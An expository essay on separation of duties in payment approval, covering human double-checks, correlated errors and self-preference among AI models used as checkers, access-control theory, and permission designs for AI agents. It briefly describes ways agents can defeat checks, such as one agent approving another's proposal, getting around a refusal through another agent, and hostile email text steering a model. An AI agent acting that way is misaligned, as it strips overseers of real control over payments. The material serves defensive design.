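Koyama and colleagues also describe why a second checker can catch fewer errors. Two people who share responsibility may each leave the work to the other, and a junior nurse may not want to correct a senior one. Repetition makes people check automatically. Nurses may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, participants completed a median of 1 of the 7 steps in the double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which fewer than half did.

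Even when staff carry out a double check, they can miss errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff had made before the double check but that had not yet reached the simulated patient. The check stopped none of them. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error and did not notice it.

### AI models as checkers

A company that can't hire enough accountants might have a second AI model approve the first one's proposals. The second model won't get tired or defer to a senior colleague, and it can read every invoice. But it may have been trained on much of the same text as the first model, and so may make the same mistakes.

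Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

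These percentages measure how often two models that have both failed give the same wrong answer, whereas the correlation *r* measures whether two checkers fail on the same cases. Both matter if the approving model works out the correct payment itself and compares its answer with the proposal. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 20 payments wrong and the approving model gets 10 of the same 20 wrong. If their wrong answers agree in 60% of those 10 cases, 6 wrong payments go out, and the other 4 are stopped because the answers don't match.

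Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. Models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set of questions, and about 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Better models are still worth having. If an upgrade cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.1 but raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.7 (invented figures), two models would let through about 1.5 wrong payments a day instead of 2.4. Two independent models with a *p* of 0.1 would let through 0.2.

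Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. They did this most for models from their own company. They underrated stronger models because they couldn't recognize correct answers to questions they would have gotten wrong. A weak model approving payments would therefore probably block some good ones as well as pass bad ones.

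Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often. A payment process could instead hold any payment that even one model flags and have a person review it. This would catch more errors, but the person would also have to check many correct payments that one model had misread.

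A model that checks its own proposals may also show *self-preference*, the tendency of a model acting as a judge to favor its own outputs over those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes this bias as a direct threat to the validity of such judgments. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it persisted even when judges had to score each output against specific criteria. The effect was stronger when a judge recognized an output as its own, especially in coding tasks.

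Researchers disagree about how much of this is favoritism. A model that got a question wrong is probably unsure of the answer, so it might prefer a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. To separate the two explanations, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with one from another model. Judges often preferred that answer too. On average, their uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods had measured, and half of the results that had pointed to self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

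A model may approve a bad payment because it favors its own work or because it lacks the knowledge to catch the error, and the remedies differ. If it favors its own work, the company can hide who wrote the proposal or use another model as approver. If it lacks the knowledge, another model with the same gap will approve the payment too. The available evidence points mostly to the second problem, so the information the approving model receives probably matters more than which company made it. It should get the original invoice and the delivery log, but not the purchasing agent's explanation of why the payment is correct, at least until it has made its own assessment.

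Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the errors of each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers. For payments, the company could plant 20 wrong invoices and record which ones each model misses. If the purchasing agent's own check misses 4 of them, and the approving model catches 16 of the 20 but only 1 of those 4, the approving model prevents one wrong payment and saves the company $5,000.

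## Enforcing the separation in software and for AI agents

An accountant can stop a bad payment only if it reaches her. In a paper office, the company could ensure this by locking the checkbook in her drawer. In software, it has to turn the rule "nobody may approve their own request" into a test that a program can run, usually a comparison of account names, and make sure that every payment goes through the test.

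### From two keys to named users

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One is *separation of privilege*: a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can keep the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The tutorial gives bank safe-deposit boxes as an example and credits the observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham.

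Two of their other principles affect whether the second key is effective. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access, including during start-up, maintenance and crash recovery. If IT staff can send payments straight to the bank while the approval software is down, the accountant's key gives no protection during the outage. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless it finds a reason to allow it. A payment with no recorded answer from the accountant should therefore stay unpaid.

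The two keys also have to go to the right people. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney addressed this in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems of the time mainly kept secrets from people without clearance, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about *integrity*, meaning that nobody changes the data improperly. In their model, users can change important data only through certified programs that keep the records consistent. The system stores a list in which each entry names a user, a program and the data the user may change with it. One entry might let the accountant run the approval program on the purchasing department's payments.

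The list also has to divide duties among users, because a computer can check that the ledger adds up but not that 2,000 boxes are in the warehouse. As in the three-way match, the evidence that the boxes arrived is that entries made by different people agree. If an AI agent fills in all the entries, their agreement is no longer evidence, since they would agree even if the warehouse were empty.

Clark and Wilson also required that no one who can certify a program or change its list of users be able to run it. Otherwise an administrator could add himself to the list, approve a payment and then remove himself.

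### Separating jobs or separating payments

In Clark and Wilson's paper, each user has a fixed set of programs. Under this *static* separation, an accountant may approve payments but may never request one. In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland objected that offices do not work this way. When invoices pile up, a purchasing officer with nothing else to do will help the clerks enter them, and a supervisor may verify a complicated invoice. But they wrote that an officer never verifies an invoice he entered, and a supervisor never authorizes payment on one she verified.

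They proposed a *dynamic* rule instead. A user may carry out a step on an item if their job allows it and they have carried out no other step on that item. To apply the rule, the software gives each invoice a label with a blank for every step. When an officer enters an invoice, the software writes the officer's user ID in the blank for that step. If the same officer then tries to verify the invoice, the software refuses because that ID is already on the label, but another officer can verify it.

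NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers an October 1987 meeting held in response to Clark and Wilson's paper. Some participants argued that the labels military systems already used could also enforce commercial rules. Nash and Poland pointed out that such labels would record which jobs allow a person to perform a step. Since purchasing officers may both enter and verify invoices, the labels would let one officer do both to the same invoice. To prevent this, the software has to compare the individuals who enter and verify each invoice.

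A dynamic rule can leave an office stuck at lunchtime, when the only supervisor present has already entered the invoice she now needs to authorize. Nash and Poland warned that if the software refuses, staff will borrow each other's passwords. They suggested letting a clerk redo the data entry step, so that the clerk's ID replaces the supervisor's on the label and she can authorize the invoice. They compared this to crossing out a signature and having someone else sign. Redoing the step preserves the separation only if the clerk reads the invoice again before taking responsibility for it.

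Two employees who may each request and approve can also agree to approve each other's invoices without either one breaking the rule. The rule also depends on what the software counts as one item. If a supplier's record and a payment to that supplier are separate items, one person could create a fictitious supplier and later approve a payment to it. To prevent this, the label on the payment needs to include whoever created the supplier or last changed its bank details.

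Static separation has a different gap. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) describes a user, Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to authorize payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can authorize payment for his own order. The company could close Bob's open orders before changing his permissions, or keep a history of who acted on them, as a dynamic rule would.

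### A hole in the permissions table

Most business software today grants permissions through *roles*, which is called role-based access control. An administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "buyer" and gives the role to users. The usual way to separate duties is to declare two roles mutually exclusive so that no user can hold both. *Segregation of Duties*, from Evolveum's documentation for its identity-management software, describes this as the basic mechanism, with the option of asking for an extra approval instead of blocking the assignment.

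Suppose a payment in the packaging company requires three permissions: to propose it, to confirm the delivery and to approve it. The company has four roles and has declared "buyer" and "payment approver" mutually exclusive.

| Role | Propose payment | Confirm delivery | Approve payment | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Yes | No | No | Ana, Ben |
| Warehouse clerk | No | Yes | No | Carl |
| Payment approver | No | No | Yes | Dina |
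| Month-end cover | No | Yes | Yes | Ben |

No single role lets someone propose a payment, confirm the delivery and approve the payment. Someone created a "month-end cover" role for the busiest days of the month, and it looks harmless because it can't propose a payment. The software reports no conflict because nobody holds both of the roles marked as mutually exclusive. But Ben is a buyer who also has the month-end cover role, so he can propose a payment, confirm a delivery that never came and approve the payment himself.

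Li and colleagues distinguish the policy that no one person can complete a payment from the role exclusion meant to enforce it. The company followed its exclusion but still broke its policy. It could make "buyer" and "month-end cover" exclusive as well, but the next new role might create the same problem. Li and colleagues discuss a stricter rule that would prevent this. If two roles are exclusive, no third role may have a permission that belongs to either of them. "Month-end cover" would then lose its permission to approve.

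A company may also want at least three people involved in a large payment. Moving "month-end cover" from Ben to Dina would stop any one person from paying alone, but Ana and Dina could still make the payment together. To enforce the three-person policy, the software has to check pairs of users as well as individuals, and 1,000 employees form 499,500 pairs. For a five-person policy, it would have to check every group of four, about 41 billion in all.

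Li and colleagues proved that the general problem, for any number of people and permissions, is *coNP-complete*. One group that breaks the policy is enough to show that the policy isn't enforced, and anyone can quickly confirm that the group breaks it. But no known method is always fast at proving that no such group exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method is possible. Checking whether users comply with a list of role exclusions is fast, which helps explain why software makers rely on exclusions. But proving that the exclusions are enough to enforce the policy is also coNP-complete.

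These results concern the worst case. To check whether any single employee can complete a payment, the software can go through the staff one at a time. Li and colleagues note that the harder checks can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good programs exist. The company could run the slow check whenever someone changes what a role permits, and the fast one whenever someone joins or changes jobs. If it had done this when it created "month-end cover", it would have found the missing exclusion before Ben got the role.

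Li and colleagues also warn that the term "dynamic separation of duty" is confusing. The American standard for role-based access control uses it for a rule that a user may not *activate* two conflicting roles in the same session. That rule limits Ben's power at any one moment, but he can still propose a payment in the morning, log out, and approve it in the afternoon under his other role. Nash and Poland's dynamic rule instead depends on what he has already done to the invoice.

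The US government's catalog of security controls, NIST Special Publication 800-53, covers separation of duties in control AC-5. An organization must decide for itself which duties need separating, document them, and define access permissions that support the separation. NIST advises that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records, and that organizations should look across all their systems, because a violation can span more than one. For example, the table above would look safe without Ben's second role, even if he could also approve payments on the bank's own website.

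### The person behind the agent

AC-5 covers the duties of individuals. An AI agent isn't an individual, so the company has to decide whose duties the agent's actions belong to. If the purchasing agent has its own account, the software records the agent as proposing a payment and the purchasing manager as approving it, and the payment passes Nash and Poland's test because the IDs differ. But the manager set the agent to work and is as likely as any requester to miss his own mistakes, so the software has to record him as a requester too.

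When GitHub, which hosts software projects, launched its coding agent in May 2025, it barred developers from approving work they had asked the agent to do. The agent submits its work as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that someone can review before they become part of the project. This restriction only matters in projects that require an approval, and vendors change such rules between releases. A team that depends on it should test it by having one developer assign the agent a task and approve the result, then checking whether GitHub counts the approval.

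Tying the agent to the manager by giving it his login makes matters worse. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a *principal* as the entity that receives permissions and is therefore the unit of accountability. If the manager and his agent are one principal, the agent gets every permission he has. If he can approve other departments' purchases, the agent can too, and the records will show that the manager approved them. A rule that a human must approve whatever an agent proposes can't be enforced, because the software can't distinguish the manager's approval from the agent's. The company also can't suspend the agent without locking out the manager.

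The opposite problem occurs when every manager's agent shares a single service account. The software records that an agent made the proposal but not which manager's agent it was, so it can't bar that manager from approving it.

Each agent therefore needs its own account, and each account needs a list of the people whose instructions it follows. The list should include anyone who can edit those instructions later. Write *P*(*a*) for the set of people behind account *a*, with a human's own account containing only that human. An approval should count only if

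*P*(requesting account) ∩ *P*(approving account) = ∅

which means that nobody is behind both accounts. When the purchasing manager sets up an eleventh agent to approve the proposals of the other ten, the manager is in both sets and the software refuses. An agent that the accountant has configured, and that the manager can't edit, would pass. The two agents might still share a model and many of its errors, which a comparison of accounts can't detect.

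An agent must not fill in the sender's name on its own messages. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, built at Amazon, in which agents send one another messages. The host software stamps each message with its sender, and the tool for sending messages has no field where the model could write a different name.

### Agents that approve for one another

Suppose a purchasing agent may propose payments but not approve them, and a finance agent may approve them. The purchasing agent asks the finance agent to approve a payment, and the finance agent, which is designed to help other agents, does so. Both agents acted within their permissions, but if the finance agent simply did what it was asked, the purchasing agent has in effect approved its own proposal.

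*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives a rule for delegation that would prevent this. When one agent hands a task to another, the second may do only what both the first agent and the person at the start of the chain were allowed to do. Software outside the agents works out the remaining permissions at each step. The purchasing manager can propose but not approve, so no agent working on his behalf can approve either, whatever permissions it has for other work. Song adds that an agent may not get around a refusal by going through another agent.

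The finance agent can still serve as an approver if the payment software, rather than the purchasing agent, sends it the case. The finance agent then works for the accountant, under her permissions and instructions, and treats the purchasing agent's message as a claim to check. Song's paper presents a method for building agents and has no benchmark of its own, so the argument for the rule depends on this reasoning.

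L3M has a similar limit on delegation. When an agent creates another, the new agent's permissions can't exceed its creator's, and no agent can grant itself permissions. Eisenach and colleagues proved these properties in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. They argue, but have not proved, that the separate checks together make the system secure.

Narrowing permissions does not by itself separate duties. An agent that can both propose and approve payments might create two new agents and give each of them one of those permissions. The new agents would have different accounts and fewer permissions than their creator, but the same party would still be behind both the proposal and the approval. The person at the top of the delegation chain therefore has to assign the two permissions to separate parties from the start.

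### Keeping the check outside the model

If a company wrote "get the accountant's approval before you pay" into the agent's instructions, the model would decide each time whether the instruction applied, and it might misread the case or follow a contrary sentence in a supplier's email. Song puts the decision in ordinary software around the model, as do Eisenach and colleagues. The model can propose a payment, but only a separate program holds the bank credentials, and that program checks for a recorded approval before paying. Eisenach and colleagues design for the case in which hostile text already controls the model's choices, so that the text can change the model's requests but not its permissions.

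Eisenach and colleagues' harness lets an agent take an action without review if the software can undo it or if a human has limited its reach in advance. By default, a reviewing model checks any other action. The reviewer is a smaller model, or the agent's own model if nobody has configured one. The agent may proceed if the reviewer finds the action safe, and a human decides only if the two still disagree after a short exchange. A mistake that both the agent and the reviewer make therefore goes through without a human seeing it. Eisenach and colleagues treat this review as an extra defense and rely on the permissions to limit the damage.

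*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies separation of duties to the documents that agents read. The system stores a company's policies and reference material, and agents can use only the published versions. In its "governed" mode, whoever writes a version can't publish it, even if they are allowed to review other people's work. The software enforces this in the interface that every program must use to change a document's status, so users can't bypass the rule by altering the buttons on their screens. In the packaging company, the rule would stop the purchasing manager from rewriting the payment policy that his agent follows and publishing the new version himself.

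The rule covers documents, not the actions agents take after reading them. It is also off by default, so new documents become available to agents at once unless the company changes a setting, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice on defaults. The system usually identifies people by email address and relies on other safeguards to prevent impersonation. If the manager's agent had its own address, the agent could write the new policy and the manager could publish it, leaving the manager in control of both steps. Sulpovar and colleagues tested how reliably the system retrieves the right documents, but did not test the publishing rule.

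### Tying an approval to one payment

The accountant approves a $5,000 payment to a packaging supplier. If someone changes the amount or the account number before the money leaves, her approval should no longer count. Banks had a device for this problem by 1990, the hand-held RGL250. Nash and Poland report that several thousand were in use. A clerk typed in a payment instruction, and two officers from different teams checked it on the screen and approved it. The device then used a secret key to calculate an eight-digit code from the instruction's details. The receiving bank or branch repeated the calculation, and if anyone had changed a significant detail on the way, the codes would not match.

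The device did not prompt the clerk for a name, so it could not detect whether one of the officers had typed in the instruction himself. The design relied on the other officer to catch him.

Software can use a *hash* to tie an approval to the exact version of a file that was reviewed. A hash is a short string calculated from the file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different string. In L3M, an agent may edit the script that builds a program, but only a human can approve the script for use. The approval is a hash of the exact bytes the human read, so any later edit invalidates it. The *Agent-First Tool API* design serves the same purpose by storing a complete copy of the proposed action and executing only that copy.

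The copy has to contain everything that determines where the money goes. Suppose the accountant approves a payment to "supplier 417" and the payment software looks up the supplier's bank account only when it pays. Somebody could change the account number in the supplier's record after she approves, and the approved instruction would still match its hash. The software should look up the number first, show it to her and include it in what she approves. Song similarly says that an approval button should apply only to the specific item and scope that the approver has been shown.

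An exact match does not stop the company from paying the same invoice twice, because an unchanged instruction matches its approval every time. The approver may want repetition. In L3M, an approved build script can run as often as needed until someone edits it, and running it again usually does little harm. But paying a supplier twice would cost the company $5,000, so the payment software should give each approval a unique number and mark it as used. A button for approving all future invoices from a supplier can't meet this requirement, because it approves payments that nobody has proposed yet.

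Marking an approval as used is hard because sending the money and recording the payment are separate operations, and the computer can crash between them. If the software sends the money first, it may restart with no record of the payment and send it again. If it marks the approval first, it may restart with the approval marked as used but the supplier unpaid. The second outcome is easier to fix, since the supplier will complain and an employee can ask the bank what happened. Song also recommends attaching an identifier to each request so that a retry does not repeat the action. A bank that receives the same identifier twice can ignore the second instruction.

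*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a design that combines all three features with a sandbox restricting what the agent's programs can reach. It reports that the design cut the share of harmful test actions that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

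## Approvers who are judged on volume or speed

Software can confirm that the accountant, and not the requester, approved a payment, but it can't show what she stood to gain by approving it. If her supervisor ranks the finance staff by how many payments they clear, she and the purchasing manager both want the payment to go out today. She may never have heard of the supplier, and the records will correctly show that one person requested the payment and another approved it.

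How strongly a score encourages an approver to approve requests depends on what it counts. A count of approvals rewards her directly for saying yes. A count of all decisions also favors approval, because refusing usually takes longer, even though it counts too. To refuse an invoice, she has to find the fault, write down a reason, answer the purchasing manager's email and look at the same invoice again next week, whereas approving it takes one click. A target for average turnaround time has much the same effect.

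### What a second minute of checking is worth

Suppose the accountant's detection rate after spending *t* minutes on a payment is

*d*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/2)

This curve is assumed rather than measured. Under this assumption, she has the same chance in each minute of finding any fault she has not yet found, so she finds the most faults in the early minutes. She would catch 39% of wrong payments after one minute, 63% after two and 92% after five.

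In the running example, 2% of payments are wrong and each wrong one costs $5,000, so an unchecked payment carries an expected loss of $100. The second minute of checking raises detection by 24 percentage points and saves the company about $24 per payment. The third minute saves about $14 and the fifth about $5. If the accountant's time costs the company $1 a minute (an invented figure), it is worth paying her to check each payment for nearly eight minutes. At her actual pace of 29 seconds per payment, she catches about 21% of the wrong payments, and the company loses roughly $79,000 a day.

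Suppose the company pays her a bonus of 50 cents for each payment she closes. In two minutes she can check two payments for a minute each and earn $1, or check one payment properly and earn 50 cents. The $24 does not affect her pay. Over an eight-hour day she closes 480 payments at the faster pace and 240 at the slower one, so a careful accountant looks half as productive. The company would need a second accountant to clear 480 payments at the slower pace, which would cost $480 a day and prevent about $11,500 in daily losses.

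That comparison assumes the payment software holds every payment the approver hasn't read. If it released unread payments at the end of the day, she would stop more errors by spending one minute each on 480 payments than two minutes each on 240, because she finds more errors in the first minute on a payment than in the second minute. In that case, speed has some value when the company can't add staff, and which payments she reads also matters.

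The company could try to fix the score by deducting money for mistakes. If the auditor found every wrong payment she let through, a deduction of about $30 for each would make her indifferent between the two ways of spending her two minutes. If he found only one in ten, the deduction would have to be about $300. But she could then earn 50 cents an item at no risk by refusing everything. The company would also have to deduct money for wrong refusals, and someone would have to work out which refusals were wrong.

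### Paying for what is easy to count

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. They showed that an employer may want weak bonuses even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Until then, economists had mostly explained weak bonuses by risk, since a worker whose pay depends on luck will want a higher average wage in return.

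In the model's simplest case, the employer can measure one task, such as closing payments, but not another, such as checking them. The worker cares only about his total effort and is willing to put in a certain amount without extra pay. On a flat salary, he gains nothing by favoring one task, so he divides his time as the employer asks. Any bonus for closing payments makes an hour of closing worth more to him than an hour of checking, so he stops checking. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract in the model is a flat salary.

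Usually the two tasks don't compete so completely. In slightly simplified notation, the best bonus rate on the measured task is then

*b* = (*V*₁ − *k* × *V*₂) / (1 + *R*)

*V*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *V*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. *k* is the effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit he adds to the measured one. *R* rises with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of risk.

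Suppose an extra minute spent clearing payments is worth $5, because some suppliers give discounts for early payment, and an extra minute of checking is worth $24. If every minute of clearing comes out of checking, the company loses $19 for each extra minute of clearing and shouldn't pay for speed at all. If a minute of clearing takes only a tenth of a minute from checking, the company gains $2.60, and a small bonus makes sense. The case against a volume bonus therefore depends on how much clearing and checking compete for the same attention, and they compete almost entirely when a person has 29 seconds per invoice.

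An accountant may check carefully out of professional pride or fear of blame. The model allows for this as effort that the worker gives without extra pay. Pride does not protect the company from the effect of the bonus, however, because in the model the bonus draws that effort away.

Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer dividing tasks between two people should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in the other, with weak ones. This is a reason to separate duties that doesn't depend on preventing theft. The company can give the purchasing manager a bonus for getting boxes to the packing line on time, and pay the accountant a salary. It loses this advantage if it gives both people a volume bonus.

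### Loan officers who find borrowers and screen them

Banks often let the same loan officer look for businesses that want to borrow and judge whether they will repay. Florian Heider and Roman Inderst modeled this combination in *Loan Prospecting* (2012). Some of what the officer learns is *soft information*, meaning impressions that no one else can easily verify. For example, he may notice that an owner avoids questions about a customer she has lost.

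The bank wants the loan officer to search hard for borrowers and to report his doubts about them. If it pays him only when it makes a loan, he has a reason to search but no reason to report his doubts. The bank could also pay him for advising against a loan, but then he gains less from finding a good borrower. Getting honest reports from someone who also has to bring in business therefore costs the bank money.

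In the model, competition makes the problem worse. When rival banks pursue the same customers, finding borrowers matters more, and banks respond by lowering their lending standards. A bank may even give up on soft information and decide from *hard information* that the officer can't distort, such as accounts and credit scores. It then ties his pay strongly to loan volume, as it would for a salesperson. This can be sensible if the bank no longer relies on his judgment, but it is a bad arrangement if the bank still treats his recommendation as a check.

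In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper tested how pay affects people who only screen applications. They had 209 loan officers from Indian banks evaluate real past applications from small businesses, and varied how the officers were paid. The researchers knew which of the originally approved loans had defaulted. One scheme paid 20 rupees for every loan an officer approved, whether or not the borrower had repaid. Another paid 50 rupees for approving a good loan and deducted 100 for approving one that had defaulted.

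Loan officers whose pay depended on repayment screened more carefully and made more profitable decisions. Paying them later or shielding them from losses weakened the effect. Both conditions are common in real banks, where a borrower can take years to default and an officer does not hand back past salary.

The officers' opinions changed along with their decisions. Officers under the more permissive pay schemes rated loans as less risky than officers under pay for performance rated the same loans. That fits the biased readings of testimony in the motorcycle lawsuit. An accountant on a volume bonus may find fewer invoices doubtful, rather than knowingly passing doubtful ones, in which case asking her to be honest won't help much.

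These officers had not recruited the borrowers and would not meet them, so the experiment isolates the effect of the approver's pay unusually well. But the stakes were small compared with a salary, and no officer's career depended on a loan in the experiment.

In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied a large US bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume and left the others on salary. They compared how lending changed in the two groups, which removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as the state of the economy.

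Paying by volume raised loan originations by about 31%, the size of loans by about 15% and the default rate by about 28%. If 4 in every 100 loans had defaulted before, about 5 would have afterwards. Whether the extra business was worth the extra defaults depends on the bank's margins, because a good loan earns interest for years. An extra approved supplier payment earns the packaging company nothing comparable, so looser approval would be harder to justify there.

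Together, the two studies suggest that the problem is what the bonus is tied to, since screening improved when pay depended on repayment and loosened when it depended on volume. A bank can eventually see which loans defaulted, but the packaging company learns that a payment was wrong only if somebody checks.

### Patent examiners with less time

Approvers can be judged on volume even without a bonus. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The office gives each examiner a set number of hours per application, about 19 on average, depending on the technology and the examiner's grade, and rates examiners on whether they keep up. An examiner who finds no good reason to reject an application has to grant it, so running out of time favors the applicant. In a payment system that pays nothing without approval, running out of time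 instead hurts the person requesting payment.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions, using data on about 1.4 million applications. The patent office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion and cuts their hours per application, typically by 10% to 15%. An examiner at the senior grade GS-14 has about half as long for the same type of application as she had at GS-7.

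After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. Each examiner was compared with herself before and after promotion, so the result can't come from lenient people being more likely to reach the higher grades. The additional patents were of below-average quality, judged by what the European and Japanese patent offices had decided about the same inventions. This suggests that examiners granted more patents because they had less time, rather than because experience had made them better at recognizing good applications.

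Halving the accountant's time from four minutes to two would have a similar effect. Under the assumed curve, her detection rate would fall from 86% to 63%, even if nobody paid her extra for speed.

Quick examination may still be the right choice. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that so few patents matter commercially that it is cheaper to examine all of them lightly and let courts examine the few that people fight over. Frakes and Wasserman repeated his calculation in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) with their own estimates of what examiners' time achieves, and found that giving examiners more time would save more in later legal costs than it would cost.

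Lemley's argument depends on a reliable second check later. Someone who wants to sell a competing product has a strong reason to challenge a bad patent. But nobody outside the packaging company, including the supplier who received the money, has a similar reason to challenge a payment for boxes that never arrived.

### A software company that set out to double its output

The most detailed evidence on what happens to approval when AI speeds up requests comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer emailed its engineers in June 2025 with a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. His measure was the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. Merging makes a pull request part of the company's software, so the measure counts only requests that were accepted.

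The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed at the date of the announcement. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change over the same months. They estimate an immediate gain of about 12%, which grew with use to about 46% under their more cautious method. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

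The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that humans approved without commenting stayed at about 50%.

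Although the share of pull requests with commented reviews fell to 21%, the number of commented reviews rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level, because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave twice as many silent approvals. This is what one would expect if reviewers have a more or less fixed amount of time for careful reading and simply click to approve the rest of the queue.

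The company did not have to undo more code, which would have been a sign that less review was letting more bad code through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and a developer's own share did not increase after they started using AI. The merge rate drifted down only a little, from 91% to 85%. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

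Several explanations fit. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The human reviews that disappeared may have caught little. Or these measures may miss the damage. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the company has changed who approves the code, and developers reverse only the faults that somebody notices. Reversals per developer went up by about 1.4 times, but pull requests went up faster. The researchers had no data on outages, defects or how hard the code will be to maintain, so they can't rule out a slower decline.

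There is also evidence that reviewers did not approve AI-written code without checking it. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

The study does not show that anyone's pay depended on the target. The target applied to the code engineers wrote, but in companies like this most reviewers also write code. An hour spent reviewing a colleague's code adds nothing to the reviewer's own count and delays the colleague's. Reviewers therefore have two reasons to be quick, though the researchers did not test whether these reasons caused the silent approvals. A doubled workload would be enough to explain them. The researchers recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how deeply, alongside the target for output,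 and deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer.

The researchers think other companies would probably gain less, because this one paid for AI tools without limits and had many new code repositories. The comparison with payments is also imperfect. Developers can reverse a bad software change the next day, and automated tests catch many faults regardless of who reviewed the change, but the money paid for the missing packaging may never be recovered.

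### What US bank supervisors ask of a reviewer

Bank supervisors have thought about reviewers' incentives for longer than software companies have. Banks use models, here meaning programs that turn data into numerical estimates, to judge things such as how likely a borrower is to repay. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on checking these models. The guidance, usually called SR 11-7, centered on *effective challenge*, which is critical review of a model by people able to find its faults and get them corrected.

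According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the model's developers and when their pay and the bank's culture support criticism. The agencies suggested tying reviewers' pay and performance ratings directly to how good, critical and unbiased their reviews were. A bonus for each model approved would create nearly the opposite incentive. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), adds that reviewers should generally have no stake in whether a model passes.

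The agencies also warned against relying on a model's users to find its faults. Users tend to complain about results that hurt their measured performance or pay, and rarely about results that help them. Similarly, a purchasing manager will report an invoice his agent wrongly held up more readily than one it wrongly paid.

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), effective challenge requires expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. The definition no longer includes incentives or mentions pay. The guidance later gives misaligned incentives between the people who build models and those who check them as an example of a possible conflict of interest. The agencies say that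 the quality of a review depends on its rigor and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organizes its risk management.

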